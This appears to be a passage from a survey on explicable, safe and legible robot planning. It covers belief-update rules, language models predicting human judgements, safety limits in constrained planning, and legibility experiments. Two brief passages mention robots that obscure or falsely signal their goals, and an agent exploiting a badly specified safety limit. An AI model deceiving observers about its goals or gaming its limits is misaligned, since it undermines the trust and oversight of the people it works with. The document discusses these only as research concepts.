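Explicable policy search assumes that watching the robot does not easily change a person's beliefs about its dynamics. Gong and Zhang consider this reasonable for deep-seated biases but not for missing information, which people may pick up quickly. Participants in Hanni and Zhang's taxi study, for example, changed their minds about the traffic after seeing which guests the taxi collected. To plan for such changes, a robot needs a rule for predicting how each action will change the person's beliefs.

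Hanni and Zhang's rule has two stages. On seeing an action, the person considers which models of the robot could explain it, then moves from their earlier belief toward those models:

bₜ(M) ∝ Σ_M′ bₜ₋₁(M′) Σ_R P(M | M′, R) · P(aₜ | R) · P(R)

Here bₜ(M) is the person's belief in model M after action aₜ. M′ is a model they may have held before, and R is a model that might explain the action. P(M | M′, R) is the probability that someone who held M′ moves to M after considering R. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

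The term P(M | M′, R) lets the robot allow for stubbornness. In the earlier calculation, seeing the robot take the detour cut the colleague's confidence in the old floor plan from 70 per cent to 4 per cent. Suppose instead that the colleague is as likely to keep their earlier belief as to adopt a model that explains the detour, and starts by treating both possible explanations as equally likely. Their confidence then falls only to 36 per cent, so the robot may need to show them more evidence or send a message.

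Hanni and Zhang tested the rule on a simulated robot stacking blocks, with 16 possible models of the robot. Over ten tasks, the simulated observer's belief in the true model rose gradually, and more slowly when 40 per cent of the observations were wrong. In four further tasks, the method's plans had the lowest possible cost, while ordinary explicable plans exceeded it by between one and two units. These simulated observers followed the same rule the robot used to predict them, so the results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Only the taxi study tested the method on people.

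People interacting with a robot also reveal their beliefs through their actions. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) proposes a robot that uses a teacher's choices to estimate what the teacher thinks it has learned. If someone teaching a card-sorting rule keeps putting red cards on the first pile, they may think the robot hasn't understood that red cards belong there. The robot could then begin its replies with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" to tell the teacher how certain it is.

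The virtual learner in the 2026 experiment by Callaghan and colleagues, described earlier, took a similar approach. It compared the teacher's cards with the predictions of several models of the teacher, including some with common biases. One bias led simulated teachers to keep showing cards that fitted the rule and neglect cards that would eliminate other possible rules.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the feedback's content from that of its timing. One comparison learner gave two ordinary statements whenever the full learner would have addressed a mistaken belief, and another gave them at random times. When the researchers compared only cards that followed two-statement feedback, teachers chose more informative cards with the full learner (p < 0.003 against each alternative), so the content mattered as well as the timing. But the researchers judged the learner only by the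 cards teachers chose, and did not check its estimates against what the teachers thought it knew. The feedback may have helped simply by reminding teachers of alternatives they had overlooked.

Robots may also be able to predict people's impressions during an encounter. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) describes a model that estimates how competent a moving robot seems and what people think it intends. It predicted these impressions better than the leading earlier model. The researchers also used it to generate alternative movements for robots that seemed incompetent, and report that perceived competence improved by 83 per cent. A robot can seem competent while doing something unexpected, so these predictions could add to an estimate of what people expect but not replace it.

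### Language models as substitute observers

Collecting people's judgements is slow, and a robot often has to choose an action before anyone can comment on it. Some researchers have therefore asked whether a large language model, trained on human writing, could predict these judgements instead. The robot would describe its plan to the model, which would predict how an observer would see it.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 20 written situations involving robots. They asked whether an observer would find the robot's behaviour explicable, predictable, legible or deliberately ambiguous. GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 people. The researchers then added details that should have made no difference, and GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of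 behaviour. When they added that the observer could not see the robot, the correct answer became "can't say", but GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. In a similar test with a blurred video of a real robot, 15 of 20 people answered correctly.

GPT-4 also changed its answers when the researchers repeated a question, but they showed this at the model's most random setting, where some variation is inevitable. The failure with the unseen robot is more serious, because an observer's beliefs depend on what that observer has seen. A model with this weakness could wrongly predict that the search robot's colleague would understand a turn that never appeared on the colleague's screen. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the same test would be a sensible check on any model a designer wanted to use.

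In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave language models the questions from three earlier studies of people. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's views on how a robot should communicate after events such as dropping a box (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking), and with ratings of how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were (0.83). Of these ratings, surprise is the closest to a measure of expectation.

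The third study looked at behaviours that people judge differently depending on whether a robot or a human performs them. No model reproduced these differences well. A model that stands in for human observers but judges robots as if they were people will miss expectations that apply only to robots. The models also tended to give higher ratings than people did, and a version of GPT-4 that worked from video frames correctly described fewer than half of the scenes. All the strong results came from written descriptions, in which someone had already picked out the relevant details.

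Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, gave five newer language models transcripts of real conversations between 25 older adults and a social robot. Answering as the robot, each model rated how the person had felt, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

| What the person reported | Correlation with the models' ratings |
|---|---|
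| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Comfort, scored as the opposite of strangeness | −0.67 to −0.44 |

The models were fairly good at recognising enjoyment but got comfort backwards. They gave nearly the same ratings each time, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake. Lockwood and colleagues think the models treated engagement as a sign of comfort, but someone can talk eagerly to a robot and still find it strange. A reversal this consistent could also come from scoring the item in the wrong direction, so their live test is a useful check. Four lab members talked to a Nao robot that ran one of the models. On a five-point scale, they rated the strangeness of the conversation at 3.5 on average, while the robot rated it at 1.25. The gap persisted throughout the conversation for only two of the four, so the live test supports the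 finding only weakly.

These correlations are lower than the best ones from 2024. Lockwood and colleagues attribute this to the model's role as a participant instead of an outside observer. Another likely reason is that Wachowiak and colleagues compared models' answers with the average answers of many people, while Lockwood and colleagues compared them with the answers of individuals, which are harder to predict. The second comparison is more relevant to a robot teammate, which usually works with particular people. The search robot might use a language model to predict what most people would expect from a robot in a damaged building, but the model could not predict what this colleague expects without information about the old floor plan.

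## Safety and performance limits on meeting expectations

Sometimes a person expects dangerous behaviour because they lack information that the robot has. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot arm that hands a box to someone at a table by putting it down at either a near spot or a far one. The person expects the near spot, where the robot might knock over a cup. This hardly matters if the cup is empty, but if it is full, the spill could give someone an electric shock. The person can't see whether the cup is full, so they expect the near spot either way.

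If the robot minimises a weighted sum of cost and distance from the expected behaviour, a large enough weight α on distance makes it risk a spill, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the far spot has a cost of 3 and is 2 units from the expected behaviour, while the near spot is the expected one and has a cost of 2. A full cup adds 10 to the near spot's cost, because there is a one in ten chance of a spill with a cost of 100. The robot then compares 12 for the near spot with 3 + 2α for the far one, and picks the near spot whenever α is above 4.5. Raising the cost of a spill to 1,000 only moves that threshold to 49.5. An infinite cost would remove the threshold, but every option with any chance of a spill would then have infinite cost, so the robot would rate a one in ten chance the same as one in a million.

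With a weight below 4.5, the robot gets this handover right, but the designer has to choose the weight before knowing which cups the robot will meet. Cost and explicability are also on different scales, so the designer cannot tell from the weight how much of its own return the robot may give up. Sreedharan and colleagues use the weighted sum in their textbook to keep the formulation simple, and treat the underlying problem as one with several objectives.

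### A limit in place of a weight

Safe explicable planning turns one of the two objectives into a limit. The robot looks for the policy that a person would most expect, but only among policies that do nearly as well as its best one:

maximise V_H(π, s) subject to V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R*(s) in every state s

Here V_H(π, s) is the average return of policy π from state s according to the person's model of the robot, and V_R(π, s) is the same quantity in the robot's model. V_R*(s) is the best return available from that state in the robot's model. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the robot may choose only among its optimal policies. If several tie, it can still pick the most expected one.

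Hanni and colleagues measure explicability by the return a policy would earn in the person's model, whereas earlier work used plan distances or KL divergence. They assume the person is a rational observer, who finds a policy more expected the higher its return would be under the person's own beliefs. They also assume the robot already has the person's model, from experts or earlier feedback.

The limit applies in every state because the robot might start in any of them. It therefore also holds at each later step, so a robot can't make up for reckless behaviour at the end by doing well early on.

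In the handover, a similar rule might allow costs up to 25 per cent above the lowest. With a full cup, the lowest cost is 3, so the limit is 3.75. The near spot has a cost of 12, so the rule excludes it however strongly the person expects it. With an empty cup, the near spot has the lowest cost and is also the one the person expects.

### The three routes under a cost limit

The search robot's lowest-cost route has a cost of 9, so the same 25 per cent rule sets a limit of 11.25. Like the earlier limit of 11, this leads the robot to the side passage, which it would not choose at any weight. Any allowance from about 22 per cent to just under 33 per cent has the same result. A smaller allowance permits only the detour, and a larger one leads the robot to clear the rubble and use the corridor.

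A designer can choose a percentage like this without knowing how anyone measured the distance between routes, which is an advantage over the weight. The colleague may not gain much, because the compromise does little to reinforce or correct their false belief. Suppose, as before, that they are 70 per cent sure of the old floor plan and give the true costs the remaining 30. The side passage is about equally likely under both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent for β = 1), so seeing the robot take it leaves their confidence at 71 per cent. The corridor would have raised it to 98 per cent, and the detour would have lowered it to 4.

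This calculation uses a percentage of cost because the published rule, a fraction of the best return, breaks down when returns are negative. The detour's return is −9. With δ = 0.8, a route would need a return of at least −7.2, and even the best route fails. Adding a reward for reaching the room makes the returns positive, but then the size of that reward decides the outcome:

| Reward for reaching the room | Return: corridor, side passage, detour | Lowest return allowed (δ = 0.8) | Robot's choice |
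|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12, −11, −9 | −7.2 | None qualifies |
| 20 | 8, 9, 11 | 8.8 | Side passage |
| 100 | 88, 89, 91 | 72.8 | Corridor |

The reward is the same for all three routes, so it doesn't affect which is best, but it does change the robot's choice under the fractional rule. A fixed allowance, such as "no more than 2.25 below the best return", would select the side passage in all three rows. Users of the fractional rule should therefore check what a given δ permits in their task.

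### Searching for policies within the limit

An ordinary Markov decision process always has at least one policy that is best from every starting state, but with the limit there may be none. If the robot gives up some return in one state to behave as expected, it may be unable to give up any in another, so one policy can be better from the first state and a different one from the second. One policy dominates another if its return in the person's model is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one. The Pareto set consists of the policies within the limit that no other such policy dominates. The designer has to choose from this set, perhaps by asking users or by favouring simple behaviour with few turns.

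Standard methods for constrained problems do not apply here because they assume a single set of dynamics. The person and the robot may disagree about what each action does, and so about how often a policy will lead to each state. Hanni and colleagues therefore search through policies directly, using either an exact method or a greedy one.

Both searches begin by discarding any action that would bring the return below the limit even if the robot took it only once and behaved optimally afterwards. No acceptable policy can include such an action. Some combinations of the remaining actions can still break the limit. With δ = 0.9, two successive actions that each lose 6 per cent of the best return are both kept, but a policy that uses both loses 12 per cent.

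The exact search then starts from the robot's optimal policy and changes one action at a time, choosing replacements that are no better in the robot's model, so each new policy does no better than its parent from any state. Once a policy breaks the limit, all its descendants would too, so the search can drop the whole branch. Along the way, it keeps a list of the policies that no other policy dominates in the person's model. The search provably finds the entire Pareto set. It would be simpler to start from the policy the person expects and improve it until it met the limit, but this could miss some of the set.

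The greedy search looks for only one policy. It also starts from the robot's optimal policy, but accepts any change that stays within the limit and does not lower the return in the person's model. It stops when it finds no more such changes. The paper gives a proof that the result always belongs to the Pareto set, but the claim does not hold in general. Suppose a robot may lose at most 10 points and passes two junctions in turn. At the first, a more expected turn loses 6 points and adds 1 to the return in the person's model. At the second, another such turn also loses 6 and adds 3. If the search considers the first junction first, it accepts that turn and must then reject the second, which would bring the total loss to 12. It won't undo the first turn, because that would lower the return in the person's model. It ends with a gain of 1, although taking only the second turn would have gained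 3 for the same loss.

The greedy search is far quicker, as these results for δ = 0.90 show:

| Test world | Policies in the Pareto set | Exact search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff (20 squares) | 3 | About 149,000 policies, 90.3 minutes | 19 policies, 0.01 minutes |
| Large cliff (400 squares) | 2 | 2,060 policies, 25.0 minutes | 27 policies, 0.4 minutes |
| Cave (25 squares) | 197 | 729 policies, 42.1 minutes | 5 policies, 0.2 minutes |

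The search examined only 149,000 of the small cliff world's 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible policies, but it still took ninety minutes on a laptop, which is a long time for a world of 20 squares. For the two larger worlds, the researchers grouped similar states and made the robot take the same action throughout each group, which reduced the cave from 2,116 states to 15 groups. The guarantees hold only if a single action suits every state in a group.

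### A cliff, a cave and a dining table

In the cliff worlds, a robot has to reach a goal at the far end of a cliff edge. It can drive along the edge without slipping, but the person believes the ground there is treacherous and expects the robot to keep well away. Hanni and colleagues use the small version to show how a designer might set the limit, δ. Ignoring discounting, driving along the edge returns 94, the longest detour returns 90, and falling off returns far less. Setting δ to 90/94, or 0.957, therefore allows the robot to be as cautious as anyone could expect but not to fall. With limits close to this, the robot moved some way back from the edge but not as far as the person expected.

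The second simulation takes place in a cave with gold coins and a wumpus, a monster that moves toward the robot. Each coin is worth 30 points and reaching the exit is worth 100, while meeting the monster loses 100 points and ends the game. The robot's movements are reliable, but the person thinks they may go wrong and so expects it to keep its distance. The optimal policy passed close to the monster to collect both coins, while the expected policy kept away and collected one. At δ = 0.90, the chosen policy collected both coins by a longer route that mostly avoided the monster. The researchers picked it from the 197 policies in the Pareto set because it kept the greatest average distance from the monster, so its caution is partly a result of how they chose it.

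In both simulations the person is more cautious than the robot. Nobody expects the robot to do anything dangerous, and the limit mainly stops it from wasting effort on precautions that are unnecessary according to its model. These tests show that the method can find compromises, but they do not reproduce the problem of the full cup.

In the physical experiment, a wheeled robot with arms, called MOVO, fetched a napkin for a woman at a dining table. She expected it to put the napkin beside her plate, unaware that a vase of water restricted the robot's reach and that the robot might tip the vase over. The robot's optimal plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, away from her. At δ = 0.85, it drove round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. At δ = 0.80, it first moved the vase out of the way.

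Both results gave her the expected outcome without the risky reach, and the robot found them because the limit let it do extra work. But the looser "safety" limit also led the robot to handle the vase. In this experiment, δ governed how much work the robot would do, while the robot's model of the table determined what counted as dangerous.

In all these tests of safe explicable planning, the researchers wrote the person's model themselves, and they report no ratings by people. The tests therefore don't show whether someone who expected a wide detour would be reassured by a narrow one. In earlier work on explicable plans, researchers did ask observers what they thought.

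### Danger that an average hides

The method assumes that dangerous behaviour has a low return, but an average return can stay high despite a rare disaster. In the handover example, a spill might cost 1,000 but be very unlikely. If the far spot costs 3 and the limit is 25 per cent above that, the near spot qualifies as long as its average cost is at most 3.75. That allows a spill in about one handover in 570. A robot that made 50 handovers a day would spill a full cup about every eleven days, and each handover would count as safe under the rule.

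A limit on how much return the robot may lose also lets it trade one kind of loss for another. The robot can use the same allowance to approach slowly or to take a small risk of causing an electric shock, and the person at the table would probably object only to the risk of shock.

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, acknowledge that tying safety to task return is not always feasible, and give each its own limit:

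maximise J_u(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ d₀ and J_C(π) ≤ d_C

J_u is a policy's average total reward from the surrogate reward function, the learned score for expected behaviour. J_R is its average task return. J_C is its average safety cost, which might count collisions or spills, so a slow but harmless route adds nothing to it. The designer sets d₀ and d_C as plain numbers instead of fractions of an optimum, which avoids the difficulty with negative returns.

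The method combines explicable policy search with constrained policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps while trying to keep each step within the limits. If the limits applied only to the finished policy, a robot learning by trial and error might tip over many cups before it learned to avoid them.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, PointGoal and PointButton, in which a small robot has to reach a target or press the right button while avoiding hazards. They then used it on a UR5 robot arm that set a table. They report that the robots learned expected behaviour, respected the safety limit and still performed the task adequately. In these tests the researchers assumed the surrogate reward, which in practice the robots would have to learn from people's comparisons. They again report no ratings by people. The experiments therefore test the search for a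 policy once the expectation is known, and leave out errors in estimating it.

Hanni and colleagues admit two weaknesses. Safety holds only on average, so rare disasters are still possible, although a designer can see the allowed rate of accidents and set it very low. The search may also find no policy that satisfies both limits. If a designer demanded a handover with a task cost of no more than 2.5 and no chance of a spill, the robot would have no acceptable option for a full cup, because the near spot could cause a spill and the far one has a task cost of 3. Someone has to decide in advance which limit to relax, and where people could get hurt, it should be the one on performance.

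Other measures deal with rare harm more directly. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, limited the probability that an exploring robot could not get back to where it started. In one example, a step east is safe with probability 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unexplored square would block the way back. A robot that must be certain of getting back does not take the step, though it would learn more by taking it. *Safe Explicable Planning* cites this work for a similar criterion, but a limit on the probability of getting stranded is easier to connect to harm than a limit on cumulative reward.

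Another option is to limit conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few outcomes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, recommends this measure for catastrophes. In the handover with one spill in 570, the near spot's average cost is 3.75, but its average over the worst 1 per cent of handovers is about 177. The far spot's cost is 3 on both measures. A limit of 10 on conditional value at risk would therefore rule out the near spot.

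A designer can also limit danger separately instead of including it in the return. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a running count of triggered dangers to a planning problem and calls a plan safe only if it can be carried out and the final count is within a limit. In its tests that limit is zero, so a robot can't make up for a single danger by doing the rest of the job well. Some actions, such as cleaning up a spill, can lower the count. Since only the final count is checked, a plan that spilled water and mopped it up later could pass even if someone had slipped in the meantime. Limiting the count at every step would rule out such plans. The scheme also requires the result of each action to be known in advance, so it doesn't cover what to do about a cup that the robot will probably miss.

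### When the robot's model is wrong

All these limits depend on the robot's model, so they don't protect anyone when the model is wrong. If a faulty sensor indicates that the full cup is empty, the robot will calculate that the near spot is well within its limit and put the box there.

There are good reasons to rely on that model when a person disagrees with it. *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases* warns that biased feedback can draw a robot away from its designed purpose, with severe consequences. People are also often wrong about a machine's mechanics. A designer who has tested a car's brakes, for example, can judge how they will perform on sleet better than the participants who expected the car to brake well.

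But people may know more than the robot about its surroundings. The search robot's colleague might have heard from firefighters that a floor is about to give way. Safe explicable planning uses the person's model only to predict what they expect, not as evidence about the world. In the cliff world, the limit could therefore make the robot less safe. If the person were right about the treacherous ground, the wide detour would be the safest route, but a robot with a strict limit would reject it as a waste of effort and, at δ = 1, drive along the edge.

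*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a system that learns a safety limit from a person. The person watches a handful of runs and stops the robot whenever they think it has reached an unsafe state. The system then compares new states with the ones it has seen, and gives a warning when they are too similar to those where the person stopped the robot. The warning threshold is set so that the system should miss no more than a chosen share of future errors. The researchers tested this on simulated quadcopters, then on real ones that switched to a backup mode when a warning came.

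This suits dangers that are partly a matter of human judgement, such as how close to a person a drone should fly. It would not help with the full cup, because someone who thinks the cup is empty has no reason to stop the robot. The share of missed errors is also measured against what the observer would have flagged, not against the accidents that would have happened. A robot could respect both kinds of limit by avoiding anything that either its own model or a person's past interventions marked as dangerous. It would then be slower and would sometimes keep back from an edge that was firm.

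When a robot is unsure of its own model, it can plan for the worse possibility. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests treating the designer's rewards as uncertain and planning conservatively, because an agent can exploit a badly specified limit. For example, a robot whose safety limit covers only cups that tip over might slide a full one off the table. A cautious robot would also treat a cup as full until it has looked inside, or ask the person, who may have just drunk from it.

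## Predictability and legibility: what the robot will do next and what it is aiming at

A robot can match a person's expectation only if the person has one. Suppose the search robot's colleague knows which room the robot is heading for, but two corridors of equal length lead there. The colleague can't tell which one the robot will take. A colleague who doesn't know the room has even less information. In either case, the robot's first few movements can supply what is missing.

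Behaviour is predictable if a person can easily tell what the robot will do next. It is legible if a person who doesn't know the robot's goal can quickly infer it. *Explicability?*, which set out a taxonomy of these terms in 2018, separates them from explicability by what the person already knows:

| Notion | Does the person know the goal? | Behaviour that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Yes | Comes close to a plan the person expects |
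| Predictability | Yes | Leaves few ways to finish the plan |
| Legibility | No | Leaves few goals the robot could be pursuing |

A plan can have one of these properties without the others. If two corridors are equally short, taking either one is explicable but hard to predict. The detour is not explicable, because the colleague doesn't expect it at the outset, but if no other route begins with the same turn, the colleague can predict the rest of it once the robot has turned.

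Researchers use "predictable" and "legible" in different ways. Zhang and colleagues call a plan predictable if an observer can name the next task. They liken this property to what others call legibility, while *Explicability?* groups the same property with predictability. In research on robot motion, "predictable" usually means matching what an observer expects, which planning researchers would call explicable.

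The taxonomy also covers robots that hide their intentions. A robot can obscure its goal by choosing behaviour that fits many goals, or deceive an observer by making a false goal look more likely than the true one. Both use the same calculations as legibility, but to conceal the robot's goal.

### Inferring a goal from a movement

It is tempting to assume that a robot that moves as expected also makes its intentions clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that the two can conflict because they depend on inferences in opposite directions. An observer who knows the goal works out the motion from it, and an observer who doesn't know the goal works it out from the motion:

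predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal)

legible motion maximises P(goal | motion so far)

In a longer account of this work, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare the difference between predictability and legibility to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but nobody expects them to do so in a diary.

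Suppose a robot is driving down a hall toward two neighbouring rooms, A and B, and an observer thinks either is equally likely to be its goal. Driving straight ahead is part of a shortest route to both rooms, so it wastes no steps for either. A swerve toward A's side adds 1 step to the best route to A and 3 to the best route to B. If the observer discounts wasted steps with the exponential rule used earlier, with β = 1, the swerve gives A a probability of

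P(A) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050) = 0.88

If the robot starts straight, an observer's probability that it is going to A is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The robot therefore takes one extra step to make its goal fairly clear. But someone who already knew that it was going to A would expect it to drive straight, so the more legible start is less predictable.

Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early part because the goal is obvious once the robot reaches it. Their planner starts from the most efficient path and adjusts it in small steps to raise the score. The resulting paths bend away from the wrong goal, much as animators exaggerate a character's movements, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate.

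To test whether the conflict occurs in practice, the researchers showed 432 people online videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that were close together. The path was either direct or curved away from the other object. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher.

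The direct paths matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points. The curved paths were more legible, scoring 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in the answers.

HERB was an exception, because its curved path matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the object from above. This disagreement is a problem for legibility as well as predictability, because the robot uses the same estimate of what people consider efficient to predict what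 they will infer from a swerve.

### How far to exaggerate

The two-room calculation depends only on the difference between the steps wasted if the goal is A and if it is B. A path that wasted 101 steps for A and 103 for B would also give A a probability of 0.88, although anyone watching would probably think the robot had broken down. A planner that maximises legibility alone can therefore exaggerate without limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) prevented this by capping how inefficient the path could be. They call the paths under the cap a trust region, because the formula reliably predicts what people will infer only for those paths.

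The researchers tested seven caps on 297 people. Legibility rose with the size of the cap up to the fourth, then levelled off. They had predicted that it would then fall, but found no significant drop. With the widest curves, most people answered very early and others waited until the end, so the scores could have missed confusion in between.

The researchers therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked them where the robot was going. People were more confident in their answers with the moderate curve that had scored best than with the direct path or the widest curve. With the widest curve, they were also more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

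Exaggerated motion can also be unsafe. In one simulation, Dragan and Srinivasa's planner moved the robot closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, to make its goal clearer. If people are nearby, a designer would need to combine legibility with a separate safety limit of the kind described earlier.

### Making the rest of a plan easy to foresee

Someone who knows a robot's goal may still need to know in what order it will do things. For example, a person cooking with a robot may know that it is going to cut the vegetables but not which it will cut first. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define a plan's t-predictability as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the others:

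P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | start, goal, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here a₁ to a_T are the plan's actions in order. When t is 0, the observer has seen no actions, and the most predictable plan is the most efficient one. When t is 1, the robot may be more predictable if it starts with a less efficient action that makes the rest of the plan easier to infer. Suppose the most efficient first action leaves two ways to finish, each with a cost of 6. With β = 1, the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. Another first action costs 1 more but leaves endings with costs of 6 and 9. The observer then gives the ending with a cost of 6 a probability of 0.95.

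A legible robot reveals a goal it already has, while a t-predictable robot has more freedom because it chooses the ending along with the actions that reveal it. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a robot must visit five targets. The shortest tour starts at target 5, after which an observer can guess that target 4 comes next but not the order of the other three. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, the order 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes obvious.

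The researchers tested this online with 200 people, who saw none, one or two of a robot's moves and predicted the rest. The model's predictions of how often people would be right correlated strongly with how often they were (r = 0.87). People predicted best when they had seen as many moves as the planner assumed they would see. The researchers had picked layouts where planning for predictability should make a large difference, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary tasks.

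In the online study, however, the robot that planned for an observer who had seen two moves often made strange opening moves. Even people who had seen two moves liked it no better than the robot that planned for an observer who had seen one. People who had seen fewer moves judged it more harshly, and one wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot as it drove to five targets. They steered a small toy robot and had to reach each of the last three targets before the larger robot did. They succeeded more often when the larger robot's first move made the rest of its route clear than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it when it made its route clear. The study was small, but it measured the team's success as well as people's opinions, which most of the experiments on explicability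 did not.

### One observer for all three notions

Researchers originally defined the three notions with different mathematics and different assumptions about the observer. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, published in 2020, derives them all from one. The observer has several possible models of the robot in mind and revises their probabilities while watching it. One of these is the unknown model described earlier, for a robot that fits none of the others. The three scores are then proportional to these probabilities:

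- Explicability is the total probability of all the models except the unknown one.
- Legibility is the total probability of those models, again excluding the unknown one, that have the robot's true goal.
- Predictability is the probability the observer gives to the way the robot will actually finish.

Under these definitions, legibility and explicability cannot be fully separated, because every model that counts toward legibility also counts toward explicability. Behaviour that fits none of the observer's models therefore scores low on both. Behaviour can still be explicable without being legible. For example, a robot on a path that leads to both the coffee and the mail is explicable, but its goal is not yet clear. Earlier researchers could study the two separately because those working on explicability usually assumed the observer had a single model, which left no goals to choose between,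 and those working on legibility gave the unknown model a probability of zero.

Adding the unknown model to the two-room example limits how far the robot should swerve. Suppose the observer also considers that the robot may be going to neither room. The observer gives this possibility a fixed weight, however the robot moves, equal to the weight of a room if the robot had wasted four steps on the way there.

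| Start | Steps wasted for A and B | P(A), two rooms only | P(A), with "neither" | P(neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Swerve | 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Wider swerve | 2 and 6 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Very wide swerve | 6 and 18 | Over 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If people consider only two rooms as possible goals, a wider swerve always makes the robot's goal clearer. Once they also consider that it may be going to neither, a moderate swerve works best, and a very wide one suggests that the robot is doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants reacted similarly to the widest curve. The unknown model limits the swerve as Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region does, but without a separate cap. Someone still has to estimate how readily people will suspect that something is wrong.

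The 2020 researchers tested their account with drawings of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. One group saw it take an odd path that made the mail impossible to reach. Under the older definition, this path should have clearly revealed that the robot was going for the coffee, but of the 30 people whose answers the researchers kept, 27 said it was going for neither. Another group saw an ordinary path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal. The researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks and had added a plant and a bin to the drawings. The result shows how people interpret an odd path when they have reason to doubt the list of goals, but not how often they have such doubts.

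A smaller test supports the claim that people are more surprised when a robot passes up many good options. Twenty-two people rated how surprising they found similar paths on two maps, with 10 meaning completely surprising. The average rating was 8.2 on the map with more good alternatives and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04).

An observer who knows that the robot is trying to signal may accept a more unusual path, because the signalling explains why the robot took it. To use this, the robot would have to estimate what the person thinks the robot believes about them, which adds another level of theory of mind.

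### Legible plans from standard planners

Most research on legibility has dealt with motion or used specially built planners. Persiani and Hellström describe a method that works with standard planning software. It has four steps:

1. A planner finds up to 200 different plans that reach the robot's goal.
2. The robot translates each plan into what the observer would see, using its estimate of the observer's model of it.
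3. After each step of a plan, it calculates how probable the observer would find each possible goal, using the ratio of plan costs described earlier.
4. It scores each plan by how clearly it indicates the true goal, averaged over all the steps, subtracts a penalty for cost, and picks the plan with the best score.

In one example of the method, a rescue robot's commander sees a map without obstacles. The robot takes a path that crosses some obstacles because the easier path would at first seem to lead to other rooms. It uses the commander's map to judge how legible a path is, and its own map to judge how hard the path is to travel.

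Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard sets of planning problems, with four possible goals in each problem. These are some of the results when the simulated observer saw every action:

| Problem set | No cost penalty: legibility | No cost penalty: plan length | Small penalty: legibility | Small penalty: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
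| Delivering packages | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
| Kitchen tasks | × 1.43 | × 1.26 | × 1.16 | × 1.11 |
| Moving on a grid | × 1.03 | × 1.35 | × 1.00 | × 1.22 |
| Detecting intruders | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

The figures compare the chosen plan with the most efficient one. In the delivery problems, a small penalty removed most of the extra length and kept a useful gain in legibility. On the grid, the robot travelled further for almost no gain in legibility. A designer therefore can't assume that legibility justifies a longer plan in a new task, and should first measure the gain and the extra length.

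Persiani and Hellström did not test the method on people, only on a simulated observer whose model was known. In the block and delivery problems, plans counted as more legible when they repeated some actions in a loop. A person who saw a robot pick up and put down the same block several times would probably think it was stuck.

### What to signal, and to whom

Recent experiments suggest that it is sometimes more useful for a robot to signal which side it will pass on than where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had people walk up and down a hallway while a robot drove the other way. A direct path along a hallway can lead to only one end, so the most predictable motion is also the most legible way to show the robot's destination, but the person still needs to know which side the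 robot will pass on.

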